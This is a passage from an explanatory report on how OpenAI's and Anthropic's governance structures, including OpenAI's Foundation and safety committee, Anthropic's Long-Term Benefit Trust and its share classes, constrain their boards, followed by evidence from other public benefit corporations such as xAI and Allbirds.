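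Other cases are harder. A board that cuts the computing power available to its safety team could call this a budget decision. Lobbying against a safety law could count as government relations, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering it. Selling models to the Pentagon raises questions about security and revenue. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation of the rule, and the memorandum names nobody to settle disagreements about its scope before they reach a court.

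The rule's weakest point is that the board first decides whether an issue concerns safety, and therefore whether it may consider money. The SSC might be able to correct the board if it reads "safety" too narrowly. The memorandum's wording suggests that if the committee takes up a decision as part of its work, the rule covers OpenAI Group's board on that decision too. But the committee can only take up matters within its authority, and the document that defines this authority is unpublished.

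#### Does the safe harbour still protect directors?

The safe harbour in section 365(b) covers "a decision implicating the balance requirement". If the mission-only rule replaces balancing on safety issues, the safe harbour may not apply to decisions on those issues. Directors could answer that the rule is OpenAI's way of balancing, which gives all the weight to the mission. Cook's opinion in the MPower case concerned ordinary balancing, so it doesn't settle the question.

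Losing the safe harbour might not hurt a careful board much, since the business judgment rule would still protect informed directors with no conflict of interest. But that rule protects only choices the directors are allowed to make, and the charter forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests on these issues. If board minutes recorded directors weighing those interests, a plaintiff could argue that they had exceeded their discretion.

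The mission-only rule might also expose OpenAI's directors to a risk of personal damages that Anthropic's directors don't face. Section 365(c) prevents a court from treating a failure to balance as bad faith, but it refers only to the balancing requirement. If it doesn't cover the mission-only rule, a plaintiff could argue that directors who knowingly broke the charter acted in bad faith, which exculpation doesn't cover. However, a board with good lawyers would probably keep evidence of a knowing breach out of its papers.

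#### Does a stockholder need 2% to sue?

A small stockholder could argue that section 367's minimum shareholding does not apply, because it covers only suits "to enforce the balancing requirement". OpenAI would probably reply that the suit is still about how much attention directors paid to the public benefit, and that Delaware's legislators wanted to reserve such disputes for large investors. This question is also open, because the section's wording favours the stockholder but its apparent purpose favours OpenAI.

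If the stockholder is right, an OpenAI engineer with a few shares could bring a lawsuit that would otherwise require a $25 billion stake. But the engineer would be asking a court to make directors ignore the value of those shares, so few other stockholders would want to help pay for the lawsuit.

### Who can enforce which term?

| Term | Where it appears | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Charter and restructuring agreements | The Foundation and the states; stockholders who meet the section 367 minimum can sue over balancing |
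| Foundation's Class N powers | Charter and restructuring agreements | The Foundation and the states |
| Mission-only rule | Charter and restructuring agreements | The Foundation and the states; stockholders too, but the minimum holding is unclear |
| SSC's approval right | Contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and restructuring agreements | The Foundation and the states |
| Nonprofit-only directors and annual public report | Restructuring agreements | The states |
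| Foundation directors' duty to the mission | Charity law and restructuring agreements | The states |

The Foundation has the fastest remedies because it can dismiss a director of OpenAI Group or halt a release without going to court. It could also sue under its contract with the company if the company ignored the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

California can sue under its memorandum in San Francisco's Superior Court. The memorandum stays in force until both parties, Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, agree in writing to end it. OpenAI Group didn't sign it. If the company failed to publish its annual report, Bonta's most direct claim would therefore be against the Foundation, for not making the company publish it. The memorandum sets no penalties, so a court would have to choose the remedy.

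Under charity law, Jennings or Bonta could also sue the Foundation's directors for betraying the mission, for example by leaving a reckless OpenAI Group board in place or approving a dangerous launch for commercial reasons. The states' authority over charities extends only to the Foundation's board. To challenge a launch this way, an attorney general would have to learn what the SSC had considered and persuade a judge that its members had failed in their duty, and the model might be on sale long before then.

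Attorneys general are also "too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit organizations", according to a ProMarket (2024) article about Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. The memorandum helps a little by letting California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only for transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, and not for reviewing a model release.

### Did the Foundation keep real control?

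The Not For Private Gain coalition thinks the outcome was much better than the December 2024 plan but worse than OpenAI's previous structure. The nonprofit used to manage the whole business and now has a direct say mainly over safety and security. It has also lost its special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have decided never to commercialise it. The coalition calls the loss "poignant" because OpenAI had created its for-profit arm to pay for that project.

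The coalition's most serious criticism is that the two boards overlap. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still did. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreements, calls this "a structural conflict of interest".

The overlap undermines the Foundation's main power, which is to remove OpenAI Group's directors. If the board neglected the mission, nine of the 11 people deciding whether to remove it would be voting on their own seats. Not For Private Gain adds that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control would chiefly protect them from large investors such as Microsoft. Founders of ordinary companies use special voting shares for the same purpose.

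OpenAI defends the shared boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who help run the company know what it is building, while a separate board of part-time volunteers might depend on what managers chose to tell it. OpenAI also argues that a richer nonprofit can do more good. In the announcement reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC* (2025), the company acknowledged making changes after talking to the states, and said that it and the public were "better for them".

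Attorney General Jennings had wanted the safety mission to come first, the nonprofit to keep control, and the terms to be financially fair to the nonprofit, and her office says the commitments achieve this. Claims Journal (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta as saying, "We secured concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose." Even Not For Private Gain concedes that state oversight might become more active, because the attorneys general now hold regular meetings and have specific promises to check.

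Lévesque (2026) is less hopeful, concluding in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that leading AI companies resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests whatever their legal structure. The attorneys general evidently took that danger seriously, since the mission-only rule would be pointless if safety and stockholders' interests never conflicted. But they left most of the enforcement of the rule to directors who also have a duty to stockholders. Kolter and Christiano don't have that duty and can press for a halt from inside the SSC, but the other directors can outvote them nine to two on the Foundation's full board.

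## Who controls Anthropic's board, and can they hold it to its mission?

No charity controls Anthropic, but the company has added a trust and a special share to the ordinary PBC form. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), created in 2023, elects some of the directors. The special share, which Anthropic issued for its stock market listing in November 2026, lets the seven founders decide who fills the seats that stockholders elect. Neither the trust nor the founders can fill a majority of the seven board seats alone. The founders have more power because they also run the company and can probably overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

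### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustees, who hold no Anthropic shares. Anthropic wanted some of its directors chosen by people who would gain nothing from a higher share price. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors don't vote on who joins.

The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the trust holds. The stock let them elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed and Anthropic raised money, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The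 warning gives the trustees time to act through the directors they elect.

The LTBT is legally a purpose trust. Most trusts hold property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee who neglects them. A purpose trust serves an aim, in this case the same aim as Anthropic's charter, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue. According to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the trust's designers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

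Neither Anthropic nor its stockholders are well suited to protecting the mission. The trustees are supposed to check the company, and stockholders seem more likely to complain that the trustees care about the mission too much. Under these terms, trustees who stopped caring about benefiting humanity would answer only to Anthropic and its investors. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

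### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them extra votes before listing, to help protect them from pressure from outside stockholders. In its October prospectus, Anthropic set out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
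|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes the "Class T directors"; no vote on general matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | None |
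| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class F stock guarantees that the founders win any general vote on which they agree, even if every other stockholder opposes them. Issuing more shares doesn't reduce Class F's 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they generally won't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

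Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. But at Anthropic the gap between votes and ownership could become very wide. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable giving, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the vote.

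Anthropic justifies this by calling its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders can ignore investors who want faster growth, but unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company. At the offering price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gives away 80% still has about $4 billion that depends on how well Anthropic's models sell.

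A majority of the founders must also agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't, its votes follow the Class A vote. Class A holders would therefore decide the outcome if the founders split over a board candidate, and if 60% of the Class A vote backed that candidate, so would 60% of the Class F votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have some additional influence in that situation. He holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

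### Who fills the seven seats?

Accounts of the board differ on how many directors the trust elects. Before the listing, loops counted four seats for the trust, two for common stockholders and one for investors who held preferred stock. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also reports that the trust has four of the seven seats. The Associated Press, working from the prospectus, reports that the trust directly elects three directors and other stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

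Anthropic writes in the prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. "Generally" is an important qualifier because the trust has a majority only if the seventh director is counted as one of its own, and the trustees can't freely choose or dismiss that director.

On these accounts, the listing gave the founders more influence over two board seats. All voting stockholders now fill the seat that preferred investors used to fill, and the founders have 50.1% of that vote. The trust can also no longer freely choose a fourth director. That change may be smaller than it looks, because loops thought a separate voting agreement, then unpublished, might already have restricted whom the trust could elect.

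The trust's apparent control of Anthropic's board allows a founder to sit on the nominating committee, which can reject the trust's nominee for the seventh seat. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose a company's nominees, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee.

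In early October 2026, six of the board's seven seats were filled. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, the preferred investors' choice, held the other three. The seventh seat had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps, whom the trust had also elected, resigned.

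### What happens if the trust and the founders disagree about a release?

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, discuss what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. A simple hypothetical example is a vote on releasing a new model that the trustees think is too dangerous to sell and the founders want to launch next week.

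The trustees can't stop the launch themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz says the trust can block important decisions, but it seems able to do so only through its directors. At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to halt a release.

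The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, who are free to disagree. Directors owe duties to Anthropic and its stockholders and must use independent judgment, no matter who elected them. Executives normally decide when to release a model, so directors who want to stop a release need a majority of the board to overrule the executives.

If all three of the trust's directors want to stop the launch and the three elected by stockholders don't, the seventh director decides. That director needed both the trust's nomination and the committee's consent, so both sides probably found the person acceptable at the time. Neither side can count on the seventh director's vote, and the trustees can't replace the director over it.

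With the seventh seat empty, the vote is three to three. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director with no conflict of interest. If the current charter keeps that rule, Dario Amodei's side wins. Without the rule, a tied motion to stop the launch would still fail, and the executives could go ahead.

The founders would also win if one of the trust's own directors agreed with them. The trustees could then dismiss and replace that director, but the model might be on sale by the time they found someone and that person learned about it. The new director would only bring the trust's side back to three votes, and removing the chief executive would also take four.

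Three directors who can't win a vote still have some influence. Delaware law lets any director inspect company records for a purpose related to the job, so they could demand to read the safety tests. They could also resign, and customers or governments would find it hard to overlook three resignations over one model. A listed company must announce a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement with the company, describe the disagreement.

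The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of the company's progress towards its mission, ends with a commentary from the trust. A commentary published once a year will usually appear too late to stop a particular launch, so it probably does more to influence the company's general direction.

The structure protects Anthropic's mission much better against outside investors than against founders who change their minds. If the founders and trustees both wanted to hold back a model and every outside stockholder wanted it released, the stockholders could sell their shares or sue, but they couldn't elect a single director over the founders' objection.

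### Can anyone overrule or dissolve the trust?

Anthropic has long acknowledged that stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities agree, which it calls a failsafe. A failsafe is useful because the trustees choose their own successors, and a group that became incompetent or corrupt could otherwise keep its power indefinitely. But if it were too easy to use, the trustees would stay in office only as long as they didn't upset the stockholders with enough votes to use it.

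*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, identifies some of the majorities needed to change the charter's provisions on the trust. One way to change them required a majority of the founders' voting stock, majorities of early investors' preferred stock, and the agreement of at least 75% of the board. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two could have blocked the change.

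In Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, loops found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. The charter required the trust's consent to convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares. He or she concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees. Section 242 of Delaware's corporation law supports that conclusion. It gives the holders of a class of stock their own vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. The trust agreement could get around this, for example by requiring the trustees to consent when enough stockholders ask them to.

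After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if they act with the employees. His conclusion is better evidence of the present position than loops's account, which predates the founders' and employees' stock. It would also explain why Anthropic gives employees Class E stock, which pays nothing and carries a vote on only a few matters, described by Popular AI as "specified protections". An employee who joins a competitor loses the stock, according to Rijo, so rivals can't gain influence by hiring Anthropic's staff.

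The trustees' position therefore depends partly on what employees think of them. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and they might refuse to weaken a trust meant to restrain the company. They also tend to own shares, and would lose money if the trust's directors kept a valuable model off the market for a year. An employee vote over a single delayed launch seems unlikely, but trustees thinking of replacing a popular director would have to consider how staff might respond.

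Outside investors can't remove the trust without the founders, who outvote them. Amazon and Google have even less say, because their Class N stock normally carries no vote. The founders' special share has made the trust safer from investors, but the trust is still exposed to the founders.

The founders would find it harder to drop the mission altogether. Since 2020, Delaware has let a PBC give up that status by an ordinary majority vote of its stockholders, unless its charter requires more. The founders have that majority, but the board has to propose the change first. For that, they would need the support of a fourth director, either the seventh or one the trust elected.

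Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Anthropic would then have roughly the same protection as any PBC, a balancing requirement that courts barely check.

### What happens when the founders leave?

Class F stock disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave for that to happen, so the founders could keep control for decades. Class T stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, so the trust may be most powerful under future trustees whose identities are still unknown.

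Class A holders would then decide the elections that the founders now control. To slow any takeover, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. A hostile investor would need several years to replace all the directors elected by stockholders, and would still face those elected by the trust. KSL notes that most large American companies have switched from this arrangement to electing every director annually, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders, but Anthropic presumably sees an advantage in a less responsive board.

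A staggered board could also make it harder for the trust to remove its own directors. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove a director from such a board only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something similar. Voting to release a dangerous model after an honest discussion probably wouldn't qualify. A charter can override this default, so the trustees could dismiss a director over a disagreement only if Anthropic's charter preserved that right.

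### Secrecy, empty seats and the choice of trustees

For more than three years, outsiders couldn't read the trust agreement. loops argued that the public had an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI models, and asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the related voting agreement. Bilanz made a similar complaint on 22 October 2026, when the company was already seeking investors. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, as Rijo reports.

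That answers most of the complaint about the rules, though it came late and as part of a share sale. It doesn't show how the trustees use their powers, such as whether they have ever objected to a release. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, expects the listing to help. He told the Associated Press that investors will ask many questions and the company will want to answer them to build trust. He thinks this incentive could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. The incentive will probably work better for matters that affect the share price than for the trustees' private advice.

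The trust has also been slow to use its main power, the right to elect directors. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, that right grew in stages, the last in November 2024. The trust's directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment. The majority lasted only a few weeks because Kreps resigned the next month, and the trust had still not replaced him by early October. During those months the trustees could have elected a fourth director on their own, but under the new structure they need the committee's consent.

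Two of the five trustee seats were also empty until October, when Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). With four trustees, a two-two split is possible. Suitable people are hard to find, since they should understand the technology but have no financial interest in Anthropic or its rivals. loops presumes that Kreps, who runs a software company, left the board because of a conflict of interest. Still, if the chief executive breaks ties on the board, an empty seat can increase the chief executive's influence.

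One of the two trustee vacancies arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He had joined the trust only that January. Trustees are supposed to be independent of management, but one who might want to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's judgment as a trustee, but Anthropic could deal with this conflict by refusing to hire trustees until a year or two after they leave the trust.

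Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October were Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. None of them made a career in AI safety research, unlike Paul Christiano, an original trustee who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

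Anthropic (2026) in effect replied to this criticism when it announced Bernanke's appointment, saying that it wants trustees with expertise in a wide range of areas. Daniela Amodei argued that AI may have larger economic effects than any other modern technology, and that Bernanke would help the company anticipate them. An economist clearly belongs on the trust, since the mission is to benefit humanity and not only to avoid catastrophe. Trustees can also recognise a capable director without knowing how to train a model.

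The trustees would need technical judgment in a dispute over a release. If Anthropic's safety researchers and its executives disagreed about whether a model could hide its intentions during testing, the trustees would have to decide which side to believe before they put pressure on a director. The board might not be able to help them much. In October, its safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has useful experience in deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But regulators have established methods for testing drugs, and nobody has equally reliable methods for testing AI. The trustees could depend less on the company by hiring their own technical advisers or giving the fifth seat to a safety researcher.

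Even well-informed trustees would have no control over what directors and managers decide from day to day, as Gadinis pointed out to the Associated Press. If they dislike a decision, their remedy is to dismiss directors, which takes work, and they might not have the power to dismiss most of the board. Dismissing Narasimhan over one launch, for instance, would also deprive the board of his experience on every later one. A threat of dismissal can work without being carried out, as it does with most employees, but directors such as Hastings have money and reputations that don't depend on keeping a seat at Anthropic. The trustees can probably influence a release most by choosing directors, years earlier, who would be willing to vote against the founders.

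## Have public benefit charters held at other companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have had their present structures for at most a little over a year, which is too short to learn much about how a mission holds up under pressure. Companies outside AI have used the PBC form since 2013. If a charter can make directors give up something valuable they would otherwise have taken, this should have happened at some of those companies by now.

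### What would show that a mission bound directors?

Four kinds of evidence could bear on this, from strongest to weakest:

1. A court order. A judge makes directors stop or reconsider something because they neglected the mission.
2. A recorded veto. Someone with the power to block a decision does so for the mission's sake, and a document such as the board's minutes shows it.
3. A costly choice. Directors turn down money and give the mission as their reason, and a desire for profit would not easily explain what they did.
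4. A mission statement. The company has written down a public benefit, which costs it almost nothing.

No court appears to have ordered a PBC's directors to serve their mission, in the MPower case or any other.

Vetoes are hard to find because boards keep their minutes private. If a director blocks a harmful project, outsiders may never learn that it existed. Managers may also drop ideas that they expect the board to reject. *A Strong First Step* (2026), a law review article in favour of public benefit corporations, argues that boards that take balancing seriously will consider all the good and bad effects of each decision, including those that don't affect profit. A board could do that for years without leaving a public record, so the shortage of recorded vetoes is only weak evidence that missions don't bind directors.

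That leaves costly choices, which are hard to interpret because responsible conduct is often profitable. Suppose a board delays a product to make it safer. To use invented percentages, a board bound by its mission would do this 80% of the time, and a board interested only in profit would do it 60% of the time, because accidents bring lawsuits and frighten customers. An observer who began by thinking the two kinds of board equally likely should raise the chance that this board is bound only from 50% to 57%. If a board interested only in profit would have delayed just 5% of the time, the same decision would raise the chance to 94%.

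The effect of a charter is also hard to separate from the founders' motives. People who choose the PBC form usually care about their mission already, and might have run an ordinary corporation in much the same way. Even if PBCs treat their workers better than their competitors do, the charters might not be the reason. Randomly assigning charters to new companies could settle the question, but few founders would agree to that. It is more practical to look at how PBCs behave after their founders leave, or when the mission becomes expensive.

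Even when directors make a sacrifice that has no commercial explanation, the charter may have permitted it without requiring it. If they turn down a high bid from someone who would be a bad owner, for instance, one would need to know that they had wanted to accept before concluding that the law obliged them to refuse.

### What have researchers measured?

Compliance is easiest to check where the law requires little judgment. Most state benefit corporation laws, for example, require companies to publish reports on their social performance (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019, *Benefit Corporations*). *An Early Report on Benefits Reports* (Murray, 2015) used hand-collected data and found that fewer than 10% of the early benefit corporations it examined had complied.

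That is a bad result for the form. Writing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable product, and if nobody makes a company write one, it is hard to see who would make it give up the product. But Murray's data come from the first years of the laws, when some owners may not have known about the duty. A company may also benefit the public without filing a report, or file a polished report and do nothing else. Researchers would struggle to repeat the count in Delaware, where PBCs can keep their reports private.

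In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon studied whether investors avoid PBCs. They identified 295 Delaware PBCs that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion (about $8.5 million each on average), much of it from ordinary profit-seeking venture capital firms. Their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of conventional companies. PBCs that sold to consumers raised more on average than those that didn't, so the researchers wondered whether some were "purpose washing", or using a social mission mainly as advertising. They suspect that PBC status is a secondary consideration for investors.

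The investors may think that a mission helps a company to grow, or they may think that it won't get in the way of profit. The study can't show which, because it covers the investment and not what directors did with the money. It also leaves out PBCs that never raised money.

Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) used newer data on every Delaware PBC in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* and found that PBCs raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. This is consistent with the earlier finding about smaller rounds, since a company can be more likely to raise money and still raise less at a time. Part of the explanation is that some venture firms want to do good. These firms invest more in PBCs after raising social-impact funds, and less after states adopt policies against environmental and social investing, which restrict what the funds' backers can ask for.

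Chen and Mezzanotti cleverly use state policies to avoid part of the selection problem, because a new policy changes what investors can do without changing who founded the companies. But the method provides evidence of investors' motives, not directors' conduct. The main finding also makes it harder to infer directors' motives from a company's choice of the public benefit form, because if the form helps a start-up raise money, a founder who cares only about profit has a reason to adopt it.

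Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) examined whether companies strengthen the weak default rules in Delaware's statute and others like it. He found 19 PBCs that were or had been listed on a stock exchange, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses. He matched each with 20 ordinary companies of similar size, incorporated in the same state and listed for the same number of years, and coded 359 charters in all. He compared features such as how hard the charter was to amend and how well the board was protected from stockholder pressure. Some PBCs had added several provisions that reinforced their commitment to public benefit, some had added none, and most fell in between.

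PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have the stronger charter provisions. Dammann infers that weak charters may partly reflect inexperienced lawyers, and advises regulators not to rush into stricter rules. He may be right, but boards that wanted a serious commitment might have chosen firms that knew how to write one, in which case the lawyers' experience would reflect the boards' intentions. His study of charters also can't show whether a strong provision ever changed a decision.

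None of these four studies measures whether directors gave up money they would otherwise have taken, which is the most important question here. To measure this, a researcher would need a list of decisions in which the mission and profit clearly conflicted, and companies rarely publish one.

### Do listed PBCs make sacrifices?

Listed companies are a little easier to assess, because they publish their accounts and explain their largest decisions. Lemonade, an insurer, donates part of its leftover premiums to charities that its customers choose. Warby Parker, which sells glasses, gives a pair to someone in need for each pair it sells. Both programmes use money that the companies could have kept for stockholders.

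Donations by companies such as Warby Parker and Lemonade are poor evidence that a charter binds anyone. Each company advertises its giving, and some customers presumably buy because of it, which gives the company a commercial reason to donate. Warby Parker began giving away glasses in 2010, three years before Delaware offered the PBC form, so its charter can't have been the original cause. Lemonade would be better evidence if its board kept donating after customers stopped caring about the donations.

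Veeva is even harder to assess, because part of its mission is to make drug companies more productive, which is also why they buy its software. Its directors could serve that mission for decades without having to disappoint any stockholders, so outsiders can learn very little from a long record of keeping it. Allbirds, a shoe company whose mission was environmental conservation, is more informative because its business failed and its board then had to decide whether to keep the mission.

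### How does a company stop being a PBC?

A board that finds its company's public benefit mission inconvenient can ask stockholders to remove the mission from the charter. Delaware originally made this difficult. Section 363 of its corporation law required special votes to adopt or abandon public benefit corporation status, but the legislature loosened those requirements twice.

| Year of the rule | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to stop being one | Special right to a buyout |
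|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of every class of stock, including non-voting stock | Two-thirds of every class, including non-voting stock | For stockholders who didn't support becoming a PBC |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote | Two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote | The same, with an exception for most listed companies |
| 2020 | Ordinary majority | Ordinary majority | None |

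The buyout right, called appraisal, let a stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to determine the fair value of the shares and make the company pay it in cash. It protected people who had invested in an ordinary company that later became a public benefit corporation. Section 363 gave no such right to people who had invested because of a company's public benefit mission if the company later amended its charter to drop that mission.

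Before 2020, holders of just over a third of the votes could stop a company from giving up its PBC status, but now it usually takes half. Section 363 of the Delaware Code now contains only a ban on mergers between PBCs and nonprofit corporations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes in *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that PBCs now "largely follow the same technical rules" as other companies.

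The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that this freedom to abandon the form raises the question of what value the statute provides, and whether a listed company can keep whatever benefits the form has. The change also made it easier to become a PBC, as Veeva, which was already listed, did in February 2021. A legislature that wants more companies to try the form has a reason to make leaving easy, since directors might not recommend a mission they could never undo. But this makes the mission weakest when the people who hold a majority of the votes no longer want it, which is when outsiders would most want it to hold.

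### xAI leaves without announcing it

xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024, so it left the form under stricter rules than Delaware's. It had incorporated as an ordinary business only a month before adopting the form, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

To end benefit status in Nevada, a company needs two-thirds of the votes of every class of its stock, including classes that normally have no vote (Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations*). If xAI followed the law, at least two-thirds of each class agreed. The voting requirement did not protect the mission because it only helps when enough stockholders want to keep the mission. Nevada also still has the buyout rule that Delaware repealed. Stockholders who object when a company becomes a benefit corporation have a right to be bought out, but the section on ending that status contains no matching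 right.

The public didn't find out for more than a year that xAI had given up its public benefit status. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among AI companies with that status in May 2025, as did the Future of Life Institute (2025) in its July index of AI companies. xAI was also still claiming the status in the lawsuit it had joined in November 2024, which accused OpenAI of betraying a public mission.

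The Future of Life Institute names nobody who objected when xAI's status changed. Its account relies partly on LASST, a legal advocacy group that wrote about xAI's status in August 2025, about 15 months after the change. By then it was too late for a protest to affect the vote, though it could still have embarrassed the company.

The Future of Life Institute also stated in its 2025 index that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission. The statute doesn't support this, because it gives the right to sue to the same people as the model law does, and they don't include an attorney general.

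Nevada requires more disclosure than Delaware. Every year, a Nevada benefit corporation must report on its social and environmental performance, assessed against an outside standard, and its board must state whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. The report is normally due within 120 days of the end of the financial year. If xAI's first financial year ended in December 2023, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, just before it stopped being a benefit corporation. Nothing shows that the deadline caused the change, but the change meant that xAI did not have to make that statement about any later year.

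### Allbirds trades its mission for computer chips

By 2026 Allbirds' shoe business was losing money. In March the company agreed to sell it, along with the Allbirds name, and in April it announced that it would rent out computer chips for AI instead. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had "zero expertise or history in the field". A financier had agreed to lend the company up to $50 million, of which it had borrowed only $3.25 million when it asked stockholders to approve the plan.

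It also asked them to end its PBC status. According to Allbirds' *Proxy Statement* (2026), the new business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". That understates the change, since data centres use a great deal of electricity. The board also considered how PBC status might affect "financing flexibility and strategic alternatives".

The directors still had to balance three interests when they made this recommendation, because the company was a PBC until the change took effect. They concluded that giving up PBC status was in the best interests of "the Company and its stockholders". Their published list of the main factors covers strategy and financing but doesn't mention the environment or other people the change might affect, though they may have discussed those interests privately. Directors surely have the most reason to consider a mission when they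 propose to delete it, but the safe harbour would probably protect these directors in any case.

Allbirds' charter required two-thirds of all votes for the change, more than Delaware's default. On 3 June, stockholders cast about 26.9 million votes in favour and 28,038 against, according to Allbirds' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The votes in favour were 85% of all the votes that stockholders could have cast.

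The higher, two-thirds threshold protected Allbirds' mission less than it appeared to, because one class of shareholders already had more than two-thirds of the votes. Allbirds had about 6.2 million Class A shares with one vote each and 2.5 million Class B shares with ten votes each. The Class B holders owned 29% of the shares but had 80% of the votes, enough to remove the mission even if every Class A holder had opposed it.

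The vote alone didn't end the company's PBC status, because the board could still abandon the amendment before filing it. The environmental mission had lost much of its purpose once Allbirds stopped making shoes. The buyer acquired the brand and the business but not the charter, because a mission binds only the company that adopted it. A board that found the balancing requirement too restrictive could therefore sell the business and leave the mission with the empty company, if its stockholders agreed.

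### What does an exit show?

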